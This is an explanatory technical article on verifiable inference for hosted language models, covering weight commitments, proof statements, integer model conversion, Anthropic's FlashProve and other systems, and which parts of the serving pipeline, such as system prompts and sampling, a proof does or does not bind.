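# Verifiable inference for hosted language models: what the proof covers and what it leaves out

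## How a hosted model produces a reply and what a proof can say about it

Verifiable inference is a group of methods for checking which computation produced a language model's reply. It matters mainly for hosted models, which a company (the provider) runs on its own machines and rents out over the internet. The customer sends text and receives text. The provider advertises a model by name, but the customer can't confirm from the reply alone that this model produced it or ran with the advertised settings.

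A provider can save money by changing how it produces a reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the usual ways: using a smaller model when traffic is heavy, storing the weights (the model's learned numbers) at lower precision, skipping layers, shortening the conversation history, substituting cheaper hidden instructions, or reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier question. According to Song, users can't detect any of these from the visible text if the provider does them rarely. Providers can also make changes without a bad motive. *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?* (Kind, 2025) argues that developers need to know when a provider has edited the input or replaced the model, because their products depend on both.

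Outside evaluators have a related problem, because they can test a model but cannot then confirm that the public gets the same one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a report on a proof system that Anthropic released in November 2026, makes this point. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives the company's list of uses, which also includes detecting a compromised server, showing that a safety analysis used a particular model, and helping regulators who allow only approved models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the account of a May 2026 meeting that two AI safety nonprofits held on evidence of this kind, adds that developers themselves want protection against insiders tampering with a deployed model. Some proposals cover more than the model. *A system overview for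 near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, sketches international rules under which developers would register every saved version of a model, and the software built around it, with an independent body.

There are three main kinds of check. In a cryptographic proof, the provider attaches to the reply a file that anyone can verify without holding the weights. This requires heavy computation, 70 to 95 times the ordinary GPU time for Anthropic's system, according to Infobae. In a rerun check, a party that holds the weights repeats all or part of the computation and compares the results. That can suit an auditor, but Song notes that the customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden text. With trusted hardware, the processor signs a report, called an attestation, of which software it loaded. The customer has to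 trust the chip's maker and its keys.

### One request through the serving pipeline

For example, an online shop might rent its assistant from a model provider. The provider stores the shop's instructions, searches the shop's pages and runs the model. All the steps below are therefore part of the provider's serving pipeline, which is everything it runs between receiving a request and returning a reply. A shopper asks, "Can I return this after 40 days?"

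The request first reaches a router, which picks a model and a machine. At this point the provider can send the request to a cheaper model, or return a stored reply without running a model.

The provider then builds the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, text that the provider or the application places before the user's message and that the user often cannot see. The shop's system prompt instructs the model to answer from the shop's policies and to promise no exceptions. A search program then looks for relevant pages and picks the returns policy, which allows refunds for 30 days and store credit on unopened items for 60. Documents or search results inserted in this way are called the retrieved context. A chat template joins the system prompt, policy page and question into one sequence and marks where each begins. A tokenizer cuts this text into tokens (words or pieces of words)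 and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For the shopper's seven-word question, the model receives several hundred numbers in total.

In the forward pass, the model runs the token sequence through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and produces one score, or logit, for every token that could come next. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) tests a proof system on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so the model computes 152,064 logits for each new token.

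A sampling rule turns those scores into one token. Its best-known setting is the temperature. At temperature 0, the server always picks the token with the highest score. The shop uses 0.7, at which the server draws at random but favours tokens with high scores, so the same question can get different answers. A single value, called the seed, determines all the random choices for one reply. The server adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the forward pass again, repeating this until the model produces a special end token, the reply reaches a length limit, or the text matches a stop string.

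Another program may then filter the result. Some providers run a classifier that can block a reply, or a second model that summarizes the first one's hidden reasoning. Finally the server converts the tokens back into text and returns it:

"No, refunds end after 30 days. Unopened items still qualify for store credit until day 60."

The second sentence is worth money to the shopper, and whether it appears depends on steps that don't involve the weights. The reply could omit it if the copy of the policy page was outdated, the length limit was tight, sampling happened to pick different tokens, or the system prompt included an instruction not to mention store credit.

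Kind writes the pipeline as O = M_P(I), where a model M with parameters P, such as the temperature, turns an input I into an output O. A provider can interfere with any of the four, and Kind asks for a separate guarantee on each. The input must reach the model unchanged, the parameters and the model must be the ones the customer requested, and the output must come back unedited. Kind thought in 2025 that the most robust schemes already gave all four. Whether a cryptographic scheme does so depends on what it proves.

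### Commitments, statements and witnesses

A toy model with two weights is enough to explain the cryptographic terms. It takes a number x and returns y = ax + b. The provider has chosen a = 3 and b = 2 and wants to keep both secret.

Before any request arrives, the provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes some data without necessarily revealing it, so that nobody can change the data later unnoticed. The committed data, here the pair (3, 2), are called the committed object. The provider opens the commitment by producing the data and a random number it mixed in, so that the published value can be recomputed from them. The lecture *Zero-Knowledge Proofs IV* (2026) defines commitments by two properties. Hiding means that commitments to two different values look alike to an observer, and binding means that two different values never lead to the same commitment.

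For a language model, the provider usually commits to the weights, often by using the root of a hash tree. The provider computes a short fingerprint of each block of weights, then fingerprints of groups of fingerprints, until only one, the root, is left. Solberg and Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, both commit to weights this way.

Suppose a customer sends x = 5 and receives y = 17. The public data are 5, 17 and the commitment. The witness is the private data that the provider uses to make the proof, here a, b and the random number. The relation is the rule that the public and private data must satisfy together. In this example, a and b must open the commitment, and 5a + b must equal 17. ZKProof (2018), a reference text from a standardization effort, defines a relation as a set of permissible pairs of public and private data. The statement is the claim that some private data form a permissible pair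 with these public data. If the provider had returned 19, it would have needed other weights, such as 3 and 4, which do not open the commitment.

A proof system is sound if a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. Wang bounds this probability at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a 32-layer model.

A 256-bit fingerprint cannot belong to a single weight file, because there are vastly more possible files than fingerprints. Some other set of weights almost certainly opens the same commitment, so a proof that suitable weights merely exist would be worth little. The commitment still offers protection because nobody can find a second opening. The proof therefore has to establish that the provider actually holds the weights. Song requires this stronger property, known as knowledge soundness. Lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, allow for it in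 their definition of soundness, which covers a cheating prover who does not know a witness as well as one for whom no witness exists.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement, but it does not hide what the model's answers reveal. In the toy example, a second query at x = 6 returns 20, and a customer who knows the form of the model can solve two equations for the two weights without looking at any proof. Some proof systems for language models, including Solberg's, are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs from that system would let a client recover every weight, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

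A proof can also be valid but old. Documentation from Zcash, a cryptocurrency built on zero-knowledge proofs, warns that someone can present a proof again after its first use. A provider could likewise answer a repeated question with last week's reply and its proof. The common remedy is a nonce, a fresh random value that the client sends with the request and the proof must contain.

### The standard statement

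Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the form that earlier proof systems for language models, such as zkLLM and zkGPT, have in common. The provider publishes the architecture of the model and a commitment to its weights. The user sends a prompt. The provider returns an output and a proof, and the user checks the proof. The public statement is the tuple

(A, x, y, Com(W))

where A is the architecture (the number, width and arrangement of the layers), x the prompt, y the output and Com(W) the commitment to the weights W. The verifier accepts exactly when some W opens the commitment and makes A produce y from x.

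The proof guarantees only what that sentence states. A part of the pipeline is bound if the provider cannot change it without the check failing, and free otherwise. A part is free if it is neither in the tuple nor fixed by the rule for getting from x to y.

The tuple does not include the model's advertised name, for instance. Gong and colleagues stress that the guarantee is relative to the commitment and does not tie the output to any outside reference model. A provider can therefore commit to a weak model, sell it under the name of a strong one, and still give a valid proof with every reply. Someone has to link the commitment to the name by other means. This is easy for a model with public weights, because anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file.

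In the shop example, x has to be the full token sequence, and the shopper has to see all of it, because the system prompt and the policy page also went into the model. If x were only the shopper's question, even an honest provider would usually be unable to make a proof, since the committed weights, applied to those seven words alone, would be unlikely to produce a sentence about this shop's 30 days. Solberg therefore requires the client to convert the text to tokens itself, receive the full sequence including any system prompt, and reject a proof over a sequence with a hidden beginning. A shop that wants to keep its instructions secret cannot use the standard statement in this form.

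Even when the full sequence is visible, the proof does not cover the steps before x or after y. It is valid whether the search program picked the current returns policy or last year's, because it starts from the sequence that the search helped to build. It is also valid if a filter later replaced y on the screen with something milder, although a shopper who compares the screen with y will notice the change.

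Sampling causes a different difficulty, because the rule "A with W produces y from x" makes sense only if x and W determine y. They do at temperature 0 but not at the shop's 0.7, so Gong and colleagues assume a public seed, committed in advance, that makes the draw repeatable. Without a seed, a relation could at most require that each token was a possible draw, and the provider could generate ten replies and return the one that suits it. Infobae notes that Anthropic's system proves only deterministic decoding, so a reply drawn at random may differ from what the proof covers.

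The relation also needs a rule for where the reply ends. Solberg observes that without one, every beginning of a valid output is also valid. For example, "No, refunds end after 30 days." would be valid even though it is only the beginning of a correct output.

Of Kind's four guarantees, the standard statement provides the model guarantee, relative to the commitment. It provides the output guarantee if the customer compares y with the text on the screen, and the input guarantee to the extent that x contains the whole input and the customer can recognize it. It provides the parameter guarantee only if someone adds the parameters to the statement.

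### Four places for a part of the pipeline

Designers can bind far more of the pipeline than the standard tuple does. Solberg's statement has five entries: the weight commitment, a decoding policy (temperature, maximum length and stop tokens), the prompt, the generated tokens and the client's nonce, from which the seed is derived. Song instead enlarges the committed object to include the tokenizer, the templates, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the stopping rule along with the weights. The two approaches have different consequences for secrecy. Any part of the pipeline can go in one of four places.

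The system prompt can be fixed in advance as part of the committed object. The provider then cannot change it between requests without publishing a new commitment. This guarantees only that the prompt stays the same. If the shop's system prompt included an instruction not to mention store credit from the start, the commitment would preserve that instruction.

An input can be included in a public statement with each request. The shopper's question belongs in this statement because it did not exist when the provider published its commitment. Even if a scheme commits only to the weights, a proof made for one prompt fails for another if the prompt is in the statement. The same is true of the temperature if it is in the statement, but the verifier has to check that the value is the one they expect. If the statement gives 1.5, a proof for a reply at temperature 1.5 is valid even when the verifier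 expected 0.7.

An input can be hidden but still checked, as part of the witness. Wang allows the prompt itself to be either public or private. If it is private, an auditor sees only a commitment to it, and the proof establishes that the computation began from the committed text. How much this check establishes depends on what constrains the hidden input. Suppose the relation in the toy model became 5a + b + s = y, where s is a secret number that the provider may pick afresh each time. Every y would then have a witness. For 19 the provider sets s = 2, and for a million it sets s = 999,983. The proof would still be sound, but it would establish nothing about the answer. A hidden system prompt that the provider can choose freely for each reply creates a milder form of the same problem. Song therefore fixes hidden prompts with a commitment, opens them as witness inside each proof, and requires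 the full token sequence to follow from committed templates and known inputs.

Song excludes from the proof whether what external tools return is true. It also excludes text from other models, such as classifiers and models that summarize reasoning, unless the provider makes a separate commitment for each one. The provider can change anything the proof doesn't cover, and the proof will still verify.

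The two designs sort the shop's request as follows.

| Part of the request | Song | Solberg |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | fixed in advance, hidden | fixed in advance, public |
| System prompt | fixed in advance, hidden | stated |
| Shopper's question | stated | stated |
| Policy page | witness, if it enters as a tool result | stated |
| Temperature 0.7 | fixed in advance | stated |
| Filter by another model | outside | outside |

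In Solberg's column nearly everything is public, so the shopper can check the policy page against the shop's website but can also read the system prompt. In Song's column the shop's secrets stay hidden, and the shopper has to trust the content of the policy page. Song's column also describes an ambitious design that one independent researcher has only partly built. The first version does not let users choose the temperature or other sampling settings, and the relation tolerates faulty computation as long as its share stays below a public threshold, which is one half by default.

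## The weights, the architecture and the arithmetic

In a proof of inference, the provider has to show that it computed with the committed weights while keeping the weight file to itself. A checksum would show only whether the file had changed, so the commitment must let a verifier check individual facts about the weights. Solberg, Anthropic and Song all make this possible by encoding the weights before hashing them.

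### From a weight file to a published root

The provider encodes the toy model's weights, 3 and 2, by treating them as the heights of a straight line at positions 0 and 1 and extending the line to positions 2 and 3, which gives 3, 2, 1, 0. This is a small Reed-Solomon code, which makes different sets of weights differ in many places once they are encoded. For example, the weights 3 and 4 become 3, 4, 5, 6. Because two different straight lines meet at most once, at least three of the four entries always differ.

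A weight tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's matrix) can have millions of entries, so a real system uses a high-degree polynomial instead of a line. Solberg's code doubles the length of the data. The encoded versions of two different tensors then differ in more than half of their positions, so a verifier who checks random positions soon finds a difference.

The provider then hashes the encoded entries to form the leaves of a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and publishes the root. To reveal one entry later, it sends the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier recomputes the hashes from the entry up to the root and compares the result with the published root. In a tree with a billion leaves, this takes about 30 hashes.

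*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses a different kind of commitment to the weights, based on elliptic curves. It builds on the proof software introduced in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). The method needs public parameters, and whoever generates them may learn a secret that makes forgery possible. Lim and Yong generated the parameters themselves, which is good enough for benchmarking, but they say a real deployment would need parameters from an authenticated ceremony.

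### From the root to one forward pass

Most of the computation in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Suppose one layer has the weight rows (3, 2) and (1, 4) and receives the input (5, 1). The correct outputs are 17 and 9. A verifier can check both at once using random factors, say 1 and 10. Multiplying each output by its factor and adding the results gives 17 + 10 × 9 = 107. Combining the weight rows in the same way gives (13, 42), and applying that row to the input gives 13 × 5 + 42 × 1, which is also 107. If the provider had claimed 17 and 8, the first sum would have been 97, which doesn't match. With factors from a large enough range, a wrong output almost never passes.

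The verifier needs only the combined row for this check, not the weights. A protocol called sumcheck goes further and reduces the claim about a whole layer to a claim about one number, which depends on all the layer's weights. The provider sends that number and shows it is correct by revealing entries of the encoded weights with their paths to the root. If the provider had used other weights, the number would not be consistent with the published root.

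Solberg's proof applies this from the end of the model to the beginning. It reduces a claim about the final scores to a claim about the last layer's input, then to one about the input of the layer before it, and so on back to the input tokens, which the verifier already knows. Each layer also produces a claim about its own weights, and the provider proves all of these claims against the same root.

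Every proof reveals a few encoded entries, which doesn't matter if the weights are public. Solberg's root can therefore serve any number of proofs. A provider with secret weights has to mix in random numbers to hide the entries, which works for only a limited number of openings. Solberg puts the limit for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, at 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider has to commit to the weights again. Both commitments hide their contents, so customers can't tell from them alone whether the weights have changed. Someone has to vouch for the new commitment, or the provider has to prove that both contain the same weights. Song claims to avoid the limit by opening the entries inside the proof, where the verifier never sees them.

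### What else defines the model

To run a model, a program needs the architecture as well as the weight file. The architecture determines, among other things, which earlier tokens each token can take into account. Compressed weights also need scales. A stored value of 5 means 0.1 if the scale is 0.02, and 0.2 if the scale is 0.04. Proof systems handle addition and multiplication well but not exponentials and similar functions, so they replace those functions with lookup tables, and changing a table changes the model. Each layer also normalizes its input, or rescales it to a standard size, using its own constants.

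These settings can greatly affect how well the converted model performs. Solberg converts published models to integers with a program that always gives the same result for the same file. One of its settings divides the available precision between queries and keys, the two sets of numbers that a model compares to decide which earlier tokens are relevant. Solberg tried two values on Qwen3-32B, an open model. The converted model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 8.6% higher than the original's with the first value and 6.6% higher with the second. The converted model also scored 2.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with the second value than with the first.

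In a more extreme case, Lim and Yong's conversion tool stored the running values that pass from layer to layer with only 12 bits, and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, produced nonsense. The model worked again at about 24 bits. A commitment to the original weights alone would have matched both versions.

### Identifiers and registries

A verifier therefore needs an identifier that covers the weights and these other settings, and must get it from a source the provider doesn't control. If the server supplied the identifier with its reply, the provider could run a cheaper model and send that model's identifier.

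Solberg uses two values, the weight commitment and a digest (a short fingerprint) of all the other constants. The client takes both from a registry, never from the server. In Solberg's tests, the verifier rejected a proof when its constants differed from the prover's. For a model with public weights, the client can instead convert the published file and recompute the root.

Lim and Yong's software produces digests of the main weight matrices and of the scales for the values that pass between layers. Lim and Yong list what a registry would still have to fix: the normalization constants, the way the software interprets the model's structure, the tokenizer version, the decoding policy and the version of the proof software, which determines how the model rounds. If the company that runs the model also registers it, they want someone else to check the model's identity.

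Song puts the whole committed object, including the prompts and rules, into one identifier. The identifier covers the weights bit for bit as the provider stores them, so 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model have different identifiers. It also covers the model's structure and the rounding errors that the provider's hardware may make. Everything except the weights is small enough for the provider to open in full inside every proof.

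A single identifier is simple to compare, but it changes whenever any part changes. A customer who sees a new one can't tell whether the provider corrected a typing error in a prompt or replaced the model. With separate values for the weights and the constants, the customer can at least see which of the two changed. Song's arrangement suits a provider that wants to keep even the number of layers secret, although Song's first version still publicly fixes the rough dimensions of some models.

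An outside evaluator can connect an identifier to test results without seeing the weights. The evaluator asks for proofs during the tests and publishes the identifier with the results. Customers can then check whether the replies they receive verify against the same identifier.

### FlashProve

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic had promised a prototype that would make outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights". The company released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) has eight authors from the company and institutions including EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

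The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. It is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. By Solberg's count, it has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. The team converted a version that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight into an integer model. The proofs hide the weights, although the weights in this test were already public.

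Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, Help Net Security reports, and produces a 6.5 MB commitment that each client downloads once. After that, one H100 graphics processor (GPU) can prove about 110 tokens per second. It proves 24 requests at a time, so a batch of 1,024-token requests takes almost four minutes. The GPU needs only 80 GB of memory because the program loads the model in pieces, but the machine also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

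Anthropic compared this with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running the same model on eight H100s. Proving took 72 times as much GPU time across the runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio for a whole conversation could be lower.

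Proofs have become much faster to generate. In 2024, zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to generate one proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic also cites VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae. At FlashProve's average speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds.

Solberg's system has different strengths, as these figures for its main test model show.

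| | Anthropic | Solberg |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion of 401 billion parameters used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, all parameters used for every token |
| Longest sequence proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Weights stay hidden | yes | no |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to verify | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
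| GPU time for proving | 72 to 94 times prompt processing in vLLM | 41 to 50 times the same computation in Solberg's own integer engine |

The ratios in the last row have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.

Anthropic's technical report, as summarized by Infobae, lists several limits. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and with at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It keeps the weights secret but not the architecture. An observer who measures how long a proof takes might learn something about the weights, a problem Anthropic left for later. The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request.

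The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound and hides what it should. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the formal guarantee covers only the slow one. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. FlashProve is an unmaintained research artifact, according to its code repository, and Ticong notes that Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its Claude services.

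### Why most proofs use an integer model

Servers normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step. This makes the result depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

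The order of the additions on a real server can depend on the program that runs the multiplication and on how many other customers' requests the server is handling at once. A different order changes the results only slightly, but that can be enough to change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. Once one token changes, every later token may change too. The same weights and prompt can therefore lead to two different replies without any cheating, which makes it hard to write a rule that accepts only the correct one.

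The order of addition doesn't affect the result when the numbers are integers. Solberg, Anthropic, and Lim and Yong therefore replace the original model with an integer version and prove statements about that version. Solberg's version multiplies 8-bit integers, keeps intermediate values at 24 bits and uses lookup tables for the remaining functions.

Integers create another problem. Proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, so a value that reaches the prime wraps around, as the hours on a clock do at 12. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion. If values could pass that limit, a cheating provider could use a wrong number that looks the same as the right one. Solberg prevents this by setting bounds on every step. In one test, Solberg removed a single bound from both the prover and the verifier, and a forged normalization step that the full system rejects then passed.

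Solberg also proves that every step has exactly one valid result. Lim and Yong can't yet claim this for their system, because its normalization check accepts a small range of values and they have not shown that all of them lead to the same tokens. When a check accepts a range like this, a proof can be sound and still leave the provider some choice over the result.

### How far the integer model differs from the original

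The usual way to compare the two models is to give both the same text and count how often they rank the same next token highest. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original in BF16, a common 16-bit floating-point format, at 86.3% of positions. The figures for two Qwen3 models were 82.4% and 88.7%. Lim and Yong found 84.8 to 84.9% agreement over 334,705 positions after repairing their conversion. FlashProve had higher agreement, at 93.2% of positions in one set of texts and 90.6% in another, but it started from a different model.

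If the models agree at 93% of positions and each position is independent, a 100-token reply will match all the way through less than once in a thousand times. Real positions aren't independent, and models are probably more certain about their own replies than about encyclopedia articles. Even so, when Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's choices, none matched at every position, as Ticong reports from the technical documentation. An honest provider that served these replies could not have proved any of them under the strict rule that each token must be the integer model's first choice. FlashProve offers a looser rule that allows other tokens, but passing it gives less assurance.

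Disagreement about single tokens doesn't necessarily make a model perform worse. Solberg's integer versions of the two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.7 percentage points below the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But a user could still notice differences in behavior. The original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers by working step by step, while the integer version began 527 that way. A common 8-bit compression method had a similar effect, with 324 such answers, so the change isn't limited to models made for proofs. Anthropic has not published task benchmark results for its integer model.

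A provider can close the gap by serving the integer model itself. Solberg wrote a server that does this and gives exactly the results that the proof covers. With one request at a time, it generated text 30% faster than the BF16 version. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. The speed seems acceptable, at least for these models, but customers would be using a different model from the one the developer originally tested, so any safety tests or benchmark scores would have to come from the integer version.

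If the provider keeps serving the floating-point model, a proof made afterwards shows only what the integer model does. Lim and Yong stress that it is not evidence of an earlier floating-point run.

### Allowing for rounding errors

Song wants to prove the computation that ordinary servers already perform. Song objects that using an integer model requires running a second model and can leak secrets. A provider can't produce a proof when its reply doesn't match the integer model's, and whether the two match depends on hidden values inside the model. A customer who sends enough requests and notes which ones fail could learn something about those values.

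Song's alternative is to accept results that are close enough. The server runs in floating point as usual and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. For a sample of blocks, the proof computes the correct result from the recorded input and checks that the recorded output is within a permitted distance of it. In the earlier example, the correct sum is 1,008, so a tolerance of 10 would accept both 1,000 and 1,010. The next check starts from the server's recorded value rather than from 1,008, which keeps small errors from building up over the layers.

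The tolerance has to allow for an honest provider's rounding errors without letting through cheating that saves money. Song tested nearly four million pieces of computation from five models and found no honest result that the method would have rejected. When Song simulated a provider that compressed all the matrix multiplications, the checks marked 68% of the individual blocks as wrong.

Some shortcuts fit within the tolerance. A server can ignore earlier tokens that have almost no influence on the next one, which changes the output by no more than an ordinary rounding error. For texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song estimates that an ideal cheat could save 34 to 55% of the computation this way, or 19 to 37% if the proof also checks one more recorded value. Song accepts this as a limit of the method and would require providers to publish the figure for each model.

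These claims come from a single-author preprint, and Song has shown them mainly on small models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and a test with a 30-billion-parameter model relied on public weights. The method has not yet been shown to work for the large, secret models it is meant for.

### Whether the committed model is genuine

All these methods tie a reply to whatever the provider committed to. Gong and colleagues show that a commitment to secret weights does not by itself prove that the weights form a genuine model requiring as much computation as its advertised size suggests. This contradicts some popular accounts. For example, the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger writes in its glossary that such a certificate includes the model's size and confirms that the computation took place.

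Gong and colleagues call for further protections that tie a valid proof to a verifiable amount of computational work. Their finding doesn't apply to models with public weights, or where the commitment has to match a known reference model. For other models, they suggest that behavioural tests, comparisons with reference models or data from the provider's machines might expose exaggerated claims, but did not test how well these would work. The problem is most serious for customers who pay by model size. A customer who tested the committed model and was satisfied with its answers still gets that model.

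## Temperature, random seeds and the choice of each token

A customer who gets the committed model can still get different replies from it, because the forward pass only produces scores, and a separate step picks a token from them. Suppose the shop's assistant has written "No, refunds end after 30 days." and only three continuations are likely. The model gives a score of 2 to "Unopened", which begins the sentence about store credit. It gives 1 to "Please", which begins a reminder to keep the receipt, and 0 to the end token, which closes the reply.

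### From scores to a token

These scores are the logits. The server turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each logit z by the temperature T, takes the exponential of the result, and divides that by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "Unopened" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits and raises the top token's probability. At temperature 0 the server uses greedy decoding, which picks the top token.

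At any other temperature, the server must draw the token at random. A common method is inverse-CDF sampling, named for the cumulative distribution function, the running total of the probabilities. The server lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and takes the token whose section contains u.

| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Section of the line | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Section of the line |
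|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unopened" | 2 | 0.665 | 0 to 0.665 | 0.867 | 0 to 0.867 |
| "Please" | 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 | 0.117 | 0.867 to 0.984 |
| End token | 0 | 0.090 | 0.910 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.984 to 1 |

If the random number u is 0.70, the server writes "Please" at temperature 1 and "Unopened" at temperature 0.5. The weights and the prompt are the same in both cases, but only one of the two replies mentions store credit.

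Most servers also let the developer exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k tokens with the highest logits. With k = 2, the server discards the end token and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269, so the reply can't end at this point. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps the same two tokens, because 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910. With p = 0.6, it keeps only "Unopened", so every reply that reaches this point goes on to mention store credit.

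A rule that a verifier can check must also fix the order of the tokens on the line. If the end token came first and "Unopened" last, a u of 0.70 would pick "Unopened" at temperature 1.

### Changes in behaviour from this step alone

In September 2025 Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults that had made its Claude models worse that summer. One fault arose on 25 August, when Anthropic changed how Claude picks tokens and exposed a bug in the compiler for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned the wrong ones. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to two other models. It switched to an exact method and accepted a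 small loss of speed.

The fault was in code that runs after the model has computed its scores, so a proof that covered only the weights and the forward pass would have been valid for every bad reply. If the proof had also covered an exact sampling rule, it would have failed for those replies, and the company might have found the bug sooner.

Sampling can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 such requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got a refusal under some settings and a compliant answer under others. Refusals were less consistent at higher temperatures. Another language model sorted the replies into refusals and answers, so some of the changes may be sorting errors. Even so, an evaluator who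 tests a model once at temperature 0 and publishes the identifier of its weights has not tested what customers get at temperature 1.

### Where existing proofs end

Wang's proof ends with the logits, the list of scores that the model's output matrix produces, which are public as the output y. A customer who receives this list can check the chosen token by finding the highest score, or by repeating the random draw if the temperature and seed are known. Without that check, the proof doesn't show that the text on the screen came from those logits. Help Net Security gives the example of an intruder who tampers with the stream of tokens on the server. Such an intruder could leave the forward pass unchanged, and Wang's proof would still verify. A provider with secret weights may also be unwilling to release the complete logits, because they reveal far more about the model than the chosen token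 does.

The phrase "end-to-end" doesn't make clear what a proof covers. Gailly and colleagues use it because their proof covers every generated token of a reply, while earlier systems covered a single token or separate components of the model. Their system certifies that the finished sequence is correct, without reproducing the loop in which a server generates one token at a time. Their code repository describes the proof as running from the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens) to "next-token argmax", the greedy choice of the token with the highest logit.

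In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build proofs for single operations, such as the non-linear functions in each layer, and join them into a proof for the whole model. Their abstract does not describe a sampling step.

FlashProve has two policies for tokens. Under the default policy, a proof covers one token, which must be the integer model's greedy choice after the text before it. Proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method in which the server does no work beyond inference. A reply doesn't need a separate proof for each token, because a single forward pass over the prompt and the finished reply gives the logits at every position. Separate proofs for a 20-token reply would take almost 20 minutes at the rate *Maverick* gives. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers also tested a check of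 every reply token and measured no difference in speed.

The looser, optional policy checks every token of a stored reply and accepts any that stays within configured limits. This accommodates replies from ordinary floating-point servers, but Ticong points out that passing doesn't establish how the text was generated. If the limits allowed two tokens at each of 20 positions, more than a million different replies could pass, and the provider could choose among them by any method. Customers need to know the limits to judge how much a pass shows.

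### Why many proofs leave out the random draw

A verifier can't recompute a randomly sampled token from the weights and prompt alone. The proof also needs a seed that both sides accept, so its designers have to add the seed to the statement being proved and set a rule for producing it. Proofs of greedy decoding don't need a seed because no token is drawn at random. Checks that rerun the model can also cover sampling, and *DiFR* (2025) reports strong detection of sampling errors with such a check.

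Servers often apply top-p by sorting the vocabulary, which takes little computation to do but a lot to prove. The proof has to show that the sorted list contains exactly the original entries and that every neighbouring pair is in the right order. Song earlier counted about 218 committed numbers per vocabulary entry in the proof for a rule that uses a sort and a separate random value for each entry. Qwen3, one of the open models in Song's tests, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so checking a single token would take about 33 million committed numbers.

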